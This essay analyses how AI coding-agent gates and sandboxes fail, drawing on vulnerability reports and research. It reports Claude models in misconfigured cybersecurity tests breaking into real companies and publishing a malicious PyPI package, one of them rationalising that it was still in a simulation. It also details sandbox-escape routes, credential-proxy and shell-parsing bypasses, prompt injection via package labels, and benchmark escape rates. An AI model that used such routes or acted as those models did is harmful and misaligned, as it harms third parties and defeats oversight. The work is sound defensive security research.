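An action can pass a permission check and still violate the policy the check is meant to enforce. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write any file there. The directory also contained the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output. One user named the billing file, which he had no permission to change, and the compiler overwrote it.

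The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, and it was. In Anderson's matrix of subjects and objects, the system looked up the compiler's row when it should have looked up the user's.

Hardy concluded that the compiler worked with authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given operation. He noted that making the compiler refuse to write to the billing file would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory, and that some requests to write there were legitimate. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The compiler's code had been correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission.

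Any trusted service that acts on a model's requests, such as a package server, a web fetcher or a deployment tool, can become a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its own authority to do something the model isn't permitted to do. If the gate checks only what the service may do, the model in effect gains the service's permissions.

The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Ask Gordon AI Flaw Allowing Code Execution* (2026) describes research by Noma Labs on a flaw involving two deputies in a row, Docker's built-in AI assistant and the gateway that connects it to its tools. The assistant read the descriptive labels on a stranger's software package and could take text in a label as an instruction. It passed the resulting request to the gateway, which treated it as coming from a trusted source, and the tool ran it with the user's privileges. Docker fixed the flaw in November 2025.

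Docker Sandboxes, by design, lets code in the sandbox use the developer's login keys. It forwards requests to the SSH agent, a program on the host that holds the keys and uses them on request. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese summary of an article by Docker, includes Docker's warning that code in the sandbox cannot copy the keys out but can use them while it runs. Only the network rules then limit where the code can log in.

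### Capabilities and narrower keys

The compiler's permission to write anywhere in its directory is an example of *ambient authority*, which a program has because of its identity or who started it, and which applies to every request it makes. Most coding agents run with ambient authority.

Hardy's alternative was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. The user has no capability for the billing file, so he cannot pass one on, and the compiler doesn't need to check names. GNU's glossary entry *confused deputy* attributes the problem to separating designation (saying which object) from authorisation (being allowed to use it), and a capability combines the two.

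For an agent, this could mean that the gate approves a request to save a chart, opens the chart's file itself and hands the executor only that open file. A confusing file name then couldn't direct the executor to a different file. But a language model names things in text, so some trusted component must turn the text into a capability, and a mistake there could again give the executor the wrong file. Capabilities also don't close covert channels. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both, which is a problem for agents on ordinary operating systems.

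Most builders instead try to approximate capabilities with credentials that permit little and expire soon, such as a token that can read one code repository for ten minutes. This follows the principle of least privilege. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes a study in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted decoy keys in 300 published software images. In the first round of 100, the median time until someone tried a key for Amazon's cloud was 51 seconds, and intruders had tried all of them within 15 minutes. A one-hour expiry would not have helped with those keys, but it would have helped with the OpenAI keys, which intruders tested early and then left alone for weeks before emptying an account in a day.

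Narrow permissions gave better protection. In the second round, nobody used the OpenAI and Anthropic keys that had restricted permissions to run a model. But the bots were presumably looking for something to resell, and a restricted key might be enough for an agent that needs one particular file.

Temporary credentials can still grant too much access, as a case at Amazon shows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports two flaws in a helper that installs packages for agents, which let an attacker run commands inside the sandbox through a crafted package name. The attacker could not escape the sandbox, but if the customer had attached a role (a set of cloud permissions), the attacker could read the role's temporary credentials from inside. The damage depended on what the customer had allowed the role to do. Amazon's first repair was incomplete,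 and the company now advises customers not to pass model-generated package names to the helper.

### Credential brokering, and a broker that failed

*Credential brokering* keeps the key out of the sandbox. The model's code sends a request without a key, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds it on the way out. Docker's *Highlights from AWS re:Invent* similarly recommends that the agent hold only its credential for the model provider and that the tools around it hold all others.

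In April 2026, the sandbox provider Daytona learned that anyone with a command line in one of its sandboxes could read the customer's credential and impersonate the customer. Its software kept the credential in the memory of a process inside the sandbox, and by default code there could gain the administrator rights needed to read it. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaw on the day a researcher reported it.

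Brokering removes that danger but creates a new deputy, the proxy, which holds every key and acts on requests from the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes uses such a proxy. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found a flaw in how it determined where a key could go, and Docker patched the flaw on November 30, 2026. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, explains the flaw most fully.

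Developers can extend Docker Sandboxes with "kits", packages of agent software and settings that often come from third parties. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which internet domains could receive each key. On later runs, the proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI or GitHub, and did not compare the destination with that record. A malicious update to the kit could specify a different server, and the proxy would send it the real key without prompting the developer. The log would show an ordinary permitted connection, with no record that the proxy had attached a key.

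This is Hardy's problem again, because the approval is attached to the service while the destination comes from somewhere else. The repair requires a destination that the developer approved and treats an approval without a destination as missing. According to PCQuest, the flaw affected 13 services, and Kennedy demonstrated it with a test credential. The findings do not show that anyone exploited it widely. The known route depends on a kit's supplier or on someone who has compromised the supplier. A model could use it only if it could change the kit, and these reports contain no claim that one could.

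Docker evidently knew that it mattered where credentials were sent. A June pre-release had an optional setting that dropped credentials whose destinations the developer had not approved, according to notes reproduced in NewReleases' *docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3*. Early in November, Docker stopped the proxy from filling in custom keys that had no listed destination. The built-in services did not get the full check for another four weeks.

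### Files that trusted programs act on later

Sometimes the model's code needs no connection to the deputy. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven ways past the limits on four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

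This works because a software project includes settings that determine which programs the developer's editor and other tools start, and when. The agent is allowed to edit the project folder because that is its job, so it can change these settings. The editor runs outside the sandbox, reads the settings and starts whatever programs they name, with the developer's full rights. On the graph, the path runs from the sandbox to a file, then to the editor, and then to everything the developer can do. The gate may have approved the write because it was harmless in itself.

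Protecting dangerous files by name proved unreliable. Cursor guarded the settings for Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, only in their usual location, but Git also accepts them in a folder with another name. Cohen and colleagues recommend treating any project setting that can start a program as sensitive, asking the user before an agent changes one, and running the helper programs under the same limits as the agent.

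Cohen and his colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for this problem, but the vendors' repairs support most of the findings. In one case the vendors disagreed about whether there was anything to repair. Some agents could reach Docker's background service, which runs on the developer's machine with high privileges and starts programs on request. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) reports that Cursor fixed its exposure, OpenAI classed the report as informational, and the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation. Users have to close a known route themselves if the vendor only documents it.

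Docker Sandboxes had the same kind of flaw, although it runs the agent inside a virtual machine. *Docker Sandboxes*, stack.watch's list of the product's vulnerabilities, includes the flaw, which was published on November 3. Code in the sandbox could change a project's Git settings to name a program, and Git on the host would start that program when the user later ran certain Docker commands.

### Test environments with an open route

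In the cases so far, the builders had closed the direct route but missed an indirect one. In three incidents at Anthropic, the direct route was open. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, models got into the real systems of three other organisations in total.

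The tests ran in environments from Irregular, an outside partner. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. Claude had instructions to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret text, with no limits on where to look.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

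The models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services without authentication. OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws to get out, but Anthropic's models already had a connection, so their strength made much less difference to whether they got out.

The false statement in the prompt probably made matters worse. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Opus 4.7 and the research model both recognised that their targets were real, but only the research model stopped. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but three incidents under different conditions are weak evidence, and that model had broken in before it stopped.

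The open route also went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, and Anthropic found them on July 24. The two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Searching old transcripts can also miss such cases. ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, an Israeli report citing Reuters, describes another break-in by an early version of Claude in January, which Anthropic found only in August despite an earlier review.

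Google seems to have had a similar problem. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* mentions a September Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models left their test environment and hacked three companies. Engadget's brief account doesn't specify whether the models exploited a flaw or used a route someone had left open.

### "These were only configuration errors"

A defender of the design might say that these cases are not evidence against it. If every path passes through a sound gate, the model cannot get around it, and someone who leaves a connection open has built a different system. Anthropic takes a related view of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a manager at the security company Forescout, also separates exploited flaws from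 configuration errors, but draws the same lesson from both: "The instructions described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another."

The defender is right that none of the cases refutes the claim about graphs. For repairs, it matters whether a failure came from an open connection or an unknown flaw, since a company can close the connection in minutes while the flaw may remain for years. But the idea only protects people once it is deployed, so the builders have to show that the graph of the machines now running has no path around the gate. A correct design document is poor evidence of that.

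The graph also changes. OSV's *Docker Sandboxes ICMP egress restriction bypass after daemon restart* (2026) describes another flaw in Docker Sandboxes, this one in a block on ICMP messages, which computers use to test and report on connections. The software applied the block when it created a sandbox's network but did not reapply it when the background service restarted. The same test would have passed before a restart and failed after it, even though no one had edited a setting.

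Updates can also change how existing rules and names work. The release notes of Docker (2026) list four stable releases between November 3 and 24, before the one that repaired the credential flaw. One made rules about web addresses ignore capitalization, and Docker advised users to review any rule that depended on it. Another made the names of the built-in agents refer to the latest published kit, so what a name refers to can change when Docker publishes a new version.

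Such gaps can last for many releases. The name-lookup flaw affected releases from 0.13.0 until 0.33.0, the flaw involving Git settings affected those from 0.31.0 until 0.50.0, and the credential flaw affected those from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0. Because these ranges overlap, even a customer who installed each update promptly would have had some route around the policy in every release from 0.13.0 to 0.54.1. None of the three flaws broke the virtual machine itself, and Docker looks worse than a company that does not publish its flaws.

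The model may also change the configuration itself. When a sandboxed agent edits a project's settings and the editor applies them, the agent has added an arrow to the graph. This kind of error comes from the design, which gave the model write access to part of its own enforcement layer, rather than from a careless administrator.

The evidence for complete mediation therefore has to come from the running system, and someone has to collect it again after every update, restart and change of settings. Anthropic writes that carefully validating all internet access paths before the tests began would have helped to reveal its problem sooner. An attempt to connect from inside the container would probably have revealed it within seconds. But such a probe tests only the routes its author thought of. It would have missed the settings file that an editor acts on the next morning, and the package server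 that opens connections only after someone finds a flaw in it. It is safer to close such routes, by removing the package server's outside connection or the agent's permission to write the settings file, than to rely on noticing when the model uses them.

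## Whether the gate judges the action that is carried out

Even with every route around it closed, the gate can fail if it checks one action and the executor performs another. A model could then propose something that looks harmless but has a different effect when it runs. The builders have to show that, for every input the model can produce, the executor performs the same action the gate checked.

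Let x be the text the model proposes, s₁ the machine's state when the gate checks x, and s₂ its state when the executor acts. The gate works out an action G(x, s₁), and the executor performs E(x, s₂). Whenever the gate allows x, the two actions must match in everything the policy depends on, such as the program, the file and the destination.

This can fail in two ways. G and E may be different functions, so the gate and the executor interpret the same text differently even though nothing on the machine has changed. Or both may interpret the text correctly, but s₁ and s₂ differ because something changed after the check. Security engineers call this second failure a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw.

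If the gate wrongly blocks a harmless command, the only harm is the inconvenience of the agent having to find another way to do the job. A gate that cannot determine exactly what a command will do can therefore list every effect the command might have, and allow it only if the policy permits all of them.

### Two examples with file paths

Suppose the policy lets an agent write anywhere under `/project`, and the agent proposes to write to `/project/../keys/login`. In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above", so the operating system resolves this path to `/keys/login`, which is outside the project folder. A gate that only checks whether the path begins with `/project/` allows the write because it doesn't resolve the two dots.

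A better gate checks where the path leads before allowing or blocking the write. Suppose the agent proposes to write to `/project/chart`, which is a *symbolic link*, a small file that points to another file. The link points to a picture elsewhere in the project, so the gate correctly allows the write. Before the operating system opens the file, a second program in the sandbox changes the link to point to `/keys/login`. The operating system follows the changed link and writes to `/keys/login`, which the gate did not approve.

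The second attack works only if other code runs between the check and the use. A coding agent can usually arrange that because it is allowed to start programs in the background.

### What went wrong with system-call filters

A program makes a system call when it needs the operating system's kernel to do something, such as open a file or a network connection. Starting in the 1990s, researchers built filters that intercepted these calls, so they could confine untrusted programs without rewriting the kernel. Such a filter is in the same position as an agent's gate, with the kernel as the executor.

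In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) describes the mistakes his team made over several versions of Janus, a system call filter. A small module inside the kernel held each call until a program outside the kernel decided whether to allow it.

One mistake in Janus was to keep a separate record of information the kernel already had. Janus recorded each network connection's protocol when a program created the connection, and looked it up later. The programmers had overlooked a call that makes an existing connection number refer to a different connection. After such a call, Janus's record was wrong, and the program could do what the policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and several other people had read it, but the error survived for several years, until a rewrite. The team then changed Janus to get the protocol from the kernel.

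Janus also had its own code for working out where a path leads, and that code was wrong too. Two programs can have different top-level folders, and some paths lead to different places depending on which program uses them. The team fixed this by having Janus call the kernel's own routine on behalf of the program it was watching, which also removed several hundred lines of code.

Symbolic links were harder, and the team first tried forbidding the dangerous operations. Janus stopped a program from creating links to files it could not use freely, but links already on the disk worked equally well for an attacker. Stopping the program from creating or renaming any link also failed, because the program could rename the folder that contained one. Janus then refused to open a path that ended in a link, but an attacker could still use a link in the middle of the path. Garfinkel concluded that forbidding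 operations alone did not seem able to solve the problem in general.

Garfinkel reports on one tool that he helped build, so his study shows what kinds of mistake are possible, but not how common they are. Four years later Watson, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, attacked three filter systems by other developers and got past all of them. One of these, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, came with 23 filters that ran on Unix. Watson tested some and inspected the rest, and found at least one flaw in 16 of them.

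Most of the flaws arose because another part of the program could change a value, such as a file path, after the filter read it and before the kernel did. The kernel copies simple values, such as numbers, as soon as a call arrives, but leaves longer ones, such as paths, in the program's own memory until it needs them. Filters that used only the number of the call, or the kernel's own record of the program's privileges, did not have this flaw, because they used the same copy as the kernel.

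Watson's attacks on the toolkit and Systrace succeeded every time, even though the gap between the two readings was short. In the toolkit, the gap often lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about 2 to 5 microseconds on his machine. In Systrace, which handed each decision to a separate program, one gap lasted over 430,000 cycles, or about 0.13 milliseconds.

The same gap let Watson falsify the record of what a program had done. Some filters replaced a dangerous value with a safe one, and he undid the change before the kernel read the value. This second attack matters for any gate that rewrites actions instead of refusing them.

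These filters seemed to meet Anderson's three requirements. They ran with the kernel's protection, every call passed through them, and they were fairly small. But the kernel uses locks to stop one part of the system from changing data while another part is using it, and the filters ran their checks outside those locks. A filter therefore could not keep a file or path unchanged between its check and the kernel's use of it.

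Developers tried to fix this without moving the filter. One system made the relevant memory read-only during a call, but the protection had flaws and could break legitimate programs that kept other data in the same block of memory. Another kept a private copy for each call, which made it significantly slower. Even a perfect copy would only stop someone from changing the text of a path. They could still use a link to make the same text refer to something else.

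Watson argued that the check should move into the kernel, where it can run while the kernel holds the lock. Linux, FreeBSD and Mac OS X already had frameworks for this, though he did not expect them to eliminate all such flaws. Some newer monitors still work from outside. In *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs*, Dileo (2021) writes that one insecure coding pattern was common in Linux monitoring tools and that he often found such problems in his audits.

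### The same flaws in coding agents

Coding agents usually send their commands to a shell, a program with its own language for combining and abbreviating commands. To determine what a command will do, the gate has to parse this language exactly as the shell does, which is difficult because the language has many special cases.

When Claude Code recognises a command as read-only, it runs the command without asking the user. Public databases of known flaws list four errors from 2025 in how it parsed commands. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) and OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025) describe errors that let an untrusted command skip the confirmation prompt. The other two errors let commands bypass the read-only check. One, listed by Miggo, allowed a command to write files anywhere on the machine. The other, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), allowed a command to run arbitrary code.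 INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) rates it 9.8 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale. Anthropic fixed all four, but each involved a different command or piece of shell syntax, so fixing one did not fix the others.

According to GitLab's two entries, reliable exploitation requires someone to put untrusted text where the model will read it. This requirement makes an attack less likely for most users, but it offers no protection if the model itself is the adversary, because the model writes the commands.

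OpenClaw can ask a person to approve a command, which makes the person part of the gate. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) reports that the approval request showed a tidied version of the command while the executor used the original, so the program that ran could differ from the one the person saw. GitLab's *GHSA-5f9p-f3w2-fwch* (2026) reports a parsing mismatch in a test version of OpenClaw's Mac app. Under some settings, the mismatch let several commands joined together pass a check against the list of allowed commands.

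Other OpenClaw flaws came from changes made after approval. GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026) describes one in which a link to the folder where a command would run could change before the command started. Garfinkel had described a very similar flaw 23 years earlier. In GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), someone could rewrite a script after a person had approved running it, so the same approved command would do something else.

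Human approval makes this kind of attack much easier to time. A person who takes ten seconds to decide leaves a gap about 75,000 times as long as the 0.13 milliseconds Watson measured.

OpenClaw's developers responded by tying the approval to the script's contents, but this worked only if the software recognised that a command would run a script. OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* reports that the software missed some less common programs for running scripts. Any fix that depends on a complete list of such programs will probably miss some too.

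Mondoo lists another parsing mismatch in OpenClaw and explains that the developers rated it only medium severity because their security model trusts the people who send commands and treats approvals as "operator guardrails". The rating is reasonable for a feature that saves a trusted person from mistakes, but it would be too low if the same feature had to stop a model looking for a way past it.

### A network filter that checks only the first connection

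Vercel Sandbox is a cloud service that runs code in small virtual machines. Its network filter sits outside the machine and lets customers list the internet domains that their code may contact. When code opens an encrypted connection, it sends the name of the site it is requesting, and the filter compares this name with the list. The filter normally forwards the connection without decrypting it.

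The site name announced at the start of a connection can differ from the one in the encrypted request. Vercel's product documentation, *Sandbox firewall*, warns that the request may then reach a different site hosted on the same infrastructure. Many hosting companies reject such requests, but the filter does not by default. Customers can have the filter decrypt the request and correct the name, though it then has to process far more input from the sandbox.

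In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported a different way past the filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate, a file that proves a site's or user's identity. While checking the certificate, the approved server could contact a server controlled by the attacker and pass data to it. The filter had nothing to block because the sandbox never connected to the attacker's server.

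The connection went to the server the filter had approved, but the data then went on to a second server, so the filter had judged only part of the action. One could also call the approved server a confused deputy. Checking the list of domains more carefully would not help, which may be why AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, calls the leak very hard to patch. He says Vercel told AIR it needed time to work out a fix. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw.

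Public testing doesn't seem to have settled the question either. In August, Vercel had offered $1 million in rewards for breaking its sandbox, and ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that getting past the network filter counted. The flaw appears to be old, so it was probably there during the contest.

### Fixed rules and learned judgement

A gate built from fixed rules is *deterministic*, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input in the same state. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that secure agents need such a gate because persuasive text cannot influence a fixed function that runs outside the model.

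A fixed function can't be persuaded, but it can give the wrong answer every time. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) describes a simple example. Claude Code's built-in list of safe commands was too broad, so an agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without a confirmation prompt, even if the gate followed the list correctly. Determinism also doesn't help if the gate misreads the command or if the file changes after the check. It helps an attacker in one respect, because an input that gets through once will get through again until someone fixes the rule.

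Engineers can collect better evidence about a gate that uses fixed rules. They can write down which inputs it accepts, compare how the gate and the executor interpret them, reproduce any failure and confirm that a repair works. They can also prove that a policy engine applies its rules exactly as written, but even a verified engine may receive a wrong description of the command.

A gate that is itself a language model has no rule to compare with the executor. Bhattarai and Vu argue that if a system separates instructions from other text only by their content, an attacker can write some text that has a nonzero probability of fooling it. They only sketch a proof, but the argument is a good reason not to promise that such a gate never fails. It does not show how often the gate fails, and the probability could be tiny.

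A gate's miss rate has to be measured, and small tests give only rough estimates. The 17% miss rate that Anthropic found for its classifier came from 52 actions. Treated as a random sample, those actions give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. If a gate misses a fraction p of attacks, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a miss to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

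Even then, the claim would hold only for attacks like those in the test, not for the rare inputs an adversary would look for. Evidence for a learned gate should therefore come from attackers who can study its answers and try again, and should include how often the gate refuses harmless work.

A language model may still be useful as a second check because it can detect that a command has nothing to do with the user's request, which a list of permitted commands cannot do. But it also has to predict what the shell will do with the command, so using a language model does not by itself ensure that the action it judges is the one the shell carries out.

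### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to *parse once*, with one trusted component interpreting the text and passing only the result to the executor. The gate can open a file and hand the open file to the executor, which then doesn't need to look up the path again. Watson cites two research systems, Ostia and Plash, that did this through a separate trusted program. For a command, the gate can work out the program and its arguments, and the executor can start that program without a shell.

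The agent then loses the shell's conveniences, such as feeding the output of one command into another, which coding agents use all the time. The trusted code also grows. About a quarter of Janus's kernel module only copied arguments to a safe place, and Garfinkel worried that a mistake there might expose the kernel's own memory. The gate also has to pass on an open file rather than a resolved path, because someone can still change what is at that path.

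Builders can also stop accepting free text. Bhattarai and Vu propose a finite set of action types, such as "send an email", each with parameters of a fixed type. The model chooses an action and fills in the parameters. A fixed function takes the action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". A trusted adapter then turns an allowed action into a real tool call. Their theorem is that if the function is correct and every action passes through it, no output from the model can cause an action that is outside the set or that the function denies.

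The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, but the assumptions are hard to make true. The adapter has to translate every action faithfully, so whether the gate judges the action that is carried out now depends on the adapter instead of the shell. This is still an improvement, because an adapter for twenty actions is much easier to check than a shell. But a single action called "run a command", with free text as its parameter, would bring back the original problem. Somebody also has to define each new action before the agent can use it, which is more practical for an assistant that handles email than for one that writes software.

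A third remedy is *default refusal*, where the gate refuses anything it cannot fully interpret. Under this rule, OpenClaw would have refused the unfamiliar script-running programs that it let through. But defaults need checking at every level. Vercel's filter refuses unlisted domains once a customer has written a list, but by default a new sandbox can contact the whole internet. On an allowed domain, a request that matches none of the customer's more detailed rules also goes through, unless the last rule rejects everything else.

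Refusing a system call can make a program less safe. Some programs start with administrator rights and give them up through a system call once they no longer need them. Garfinkel found that several common ones did not check whether that call had succeeded, so if a filter refused it, the program kept running with full rights. He recommended that the filter either allow such calls or stop the program.

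The last remedy is to bind the approval to the exact action. The gate records the program, its arguments, the folder, and a *cryptographic hash* of any script, which is a short fingerprint that changes when the contents change. The executor compares this record with what it is about to run. It must then run the same copy it compared, because someone can otherwise change the file in between. The record must also include everything the policy depends on. Docker's credential proxy failed because the approval it checked named the service but not the destination. A script may load dozens of other files, and if the approval covers all of them, a developer has to approve the command again after almost every edit.

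For a coding agent, even an exact match between the approved command and the executed one does not cover the programs that the command starts. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes an operating system for agents that connects each permission to the system calls it should allow. If the gate approves running a test suite that the model has just written, the executor may run exactly those tests, but the gate could not reliably predict what they would do, so the sandbox has to limit any damage.

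## Whether the sandbox holds against code the model runs

A program that the gate has allowed can escape the sandbox through a flaw in any software that processes its requests on the host, the machine that the sandbox runs on. How well the sandbox confines the program therefore depends largely on how much of that software there is.

### What the code can reach

A *container* gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still sends its system calls to the host's kernel, which also serves everything else on the machine. A single serious flaw in that kernel can let the program escape, and so can a flaw in the container runtime, the software that sets up and starts containers. Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on the Mac, the tools behind Claude Code's sandbox, set their limits differently but also depend on the host's kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026)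 groups all of these as shared-kernel isolation.

A *user-space kernel* such as Google's gVisor stands between the program and the host's kernel. gVisor runs as an ordinary process, does much of a kernel's work itself, and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. To escape, an attacker normally needs one flaw to take over gVisor and another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor can still call. System calls are slower under gVisor, and some programs don't run.

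A *virtual machine* has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. An attacker who breaks the guest kernel controls only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, which divides the processor and memory among virtual machines, or in the program that imitates a disk, a network card and other devices for the guest. Amazon's Firecracker runs *microVMs*, which have only a few simple devices, so relatively little code on the host handles the guest's requests.

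On Linux, code in a microVM can still reach part of the host's kernel, because KVM, the usual hypervisor there, is part of that kernel. A guest can reach much less of the kernel than a container can, but a flaw in the part it does reach may let the guest take control of the whole machine. Prasakis's argument that a microVM puts the host's kernel out of reach is therefore too strong for Linux.

A *confidential virtual machine* uses hardware to encrypt the guest's memory, so that whoever runs the host can't read it. This protects the guest from the host, but a sandbox has to protect the host from the guest, so a confidential virtual machine confines a model's code no better than an ordinary one. It could, however, help keep a gate's secrets safe on a host that an attacker has taken over.

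| Kind of isolation | What the model's code can reach | Whose bug breaks the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host kernel's system calls | The host kernel or the container runtime |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The substitute kernel | Usually the substitute kernel, then the host kernel |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hypervisor and a few imitated devices | The hypervisor or the device program |
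| Confidential virtual machine | The same as for any virtual machine | The same, for protecting the host; the processor or its firmware, for protecting the guest's secrets |

A sandbox, however strong, restricts only what runs inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools, its connections to outside tools and the scripts that users attach to it still run on the host. Putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine restricts those too. Many developers use no sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in one. He recruited mostly through his own contacts and his university, so the figure is only a rough indication.

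### Measuring escapes from containers

Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can break out of containers. They presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 18 tasks puts a model in a container with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to read a file, the flag, on the machine outside. The model has internet access but no search tool, and a command shell, usually with administrator rights inside the container. In the prompt, the researchers tell it to escape but not which weakness to look for.

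A test of whether a model can escape its container needs a second barrier in case the model succeeds. The researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine and put the flag in the virtual machine's file system, so a model that broke out of the container was still confined to the virtual machine.

Four tasks concern orchestration software, which manages large numbers of containers. Eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and six concern the kernel. A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. A level 1 task involves an obvious mistake in the settings that takes less than ten minutes to exploit, while a level 5 task takes one to two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and no two raters differed by more than two levels on any task. Six tasks are at levels 1 and 2, seven at level 3, and five at levels 4 and 5.

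The researchers first tested nine models, with five runs per model and task. Each run had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its runs and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. Large models did well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3, and no model succeeded at level 4 or 5.

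Many runs cost about a dollar. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. This trend is an average over very different flaws, and Marchand and colleagues warn that failure at one budget doesn't mean a larger one would fail too. The best way to use the budget also depends on the flaw. On one task, successful runs all needed a similar number of tokens, so cutting runs short would have wasted them. On another, the number varied widely, so several short attempts might work as well as a long one.

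Finding the weakness was one of the obstacles. When the researchers told the models what it was, both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 made much faster progress early on. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Defenders can't assume that an attacker will have to search for a weakness, since most of these weaknesses are in public databases.

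A low score can also mean that the model stopped trying. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, far fewer than the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But they also found that it gave up before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and that about 46% of all its runs contained language resembling a refusal. Failed runs by Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 almost always continued to the token limit. GPT-5.2's score is a poor measure of how well it would do if someone removed its reluctance.

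### Five months later

Soon after publishing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with budgets of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original. Claude Mythos Preview solved each of the 18 tasks in at least one of five runs. It failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding after the agent damaged it. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed in about a third of their runs, and 47% to 65% of those failures involved a broken sandbox.

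The researchers count a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That is reasonable if a crash stops the run and somebody investigates, but if software restarts the container, the model gets another try. A crash is also poor evidence that the boundary would have held, because it often means the exploit had already reached the kernel or runtime and needed only more care. None of Mythos Preview's failures shows that it had run out of approaches while the sandbox was still intact.

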